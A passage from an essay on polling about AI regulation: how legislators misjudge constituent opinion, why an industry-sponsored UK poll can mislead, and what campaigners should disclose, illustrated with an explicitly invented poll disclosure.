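Even strong public support has little influence if legislators don't know about it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2013), in *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, asked nearly 2,000 candidates for US state legislatures to estimate opinion in their own districts on issues such as universal health care and same-sex marriage. Conservative politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were by more than 20 percentage points on average. Liberal politicians also overestimated their constituents'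 conservatism, but only by several points.

An error that large can make a majority look like a minority. If 64% of a district supports the testing rule and its representative underestimates support by 20 points, she will think only 44% support it. But the study is old, and AI wasn't one of the issues it covered. AI also divides the parties less than health care does, so politicians could misjudge opinion on it in either direction.

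Testing whether politicians know what voters think about AI would require asking them to estimate voters' views. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) surveyed 102 British MPs and 2,004 adults about their own attitudes. Comparing the answers can show whether MPs and the public disagree about AI, but an MP who disagrees with voters may still know what they think. The sample of 102 of the 650 MPs also has a margin of error of about nine points, even if it was random.

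### What a communicator should disclose

A poll can correct a legislator's mistaken belief only if the legislator trusts it. The communicator should disclose who paid for the poll, the exact question, the answer options, and anything respondents read beforehand.

An industry poll shows why each of these matters. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey of British voters that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, commissioned from the pollster Freshwater Strategy. A majority found it concerning that the UK might regulate AI more than other countries, which could slow innovation and drive companies abroad. In the King's College London survey, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation even if it slowed development. The results are compatible, because people can be concerned about a loss and still accept it. A minister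 who saw only one result, without its wording or sponsor, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The same article reports that 69% of AI users worried about being at a disadvantage if AI tools were no longer available, and presents this as a risk of stricter rules. But few proposed regulations would take the tools away, so the figure is poor evidence of opposition to regulation. Readers could have noticed this if the article had quoted the question in full.

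Campaigners for regulation should meet the same standard. For an invented poll on the testing rule, a full disclosure could be as short as this:

> We campaign for AI testing and paid for this poll. In March 2027, a polling company asked 2,000 UK adults whether they supported or opposed a law that would delay new AI models by 90 days for government safety tests. Respondents first read one argument for the law and one against. Of these respondents, 58% supported the law, 27% opposed it and 15% weren't sure. When a separate group could choose voluntary tests instead, 49% chose the law.

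A campaigner will most want to leave out the last sentence, but it reports the result an opponent is most likely to find. A legislator who first hears about the 49% from an opponent may not trust the campaigner's next poll.

Reports should also label their interpretations. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults, puts its advice in separate sections marked "Strategic Implication" and says that readers may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A campaign that won support for testing by talking about children could likewise report public support for the tests as a finding, and label the claim that the tests would also help prevent a catastrophe as its own opinion.
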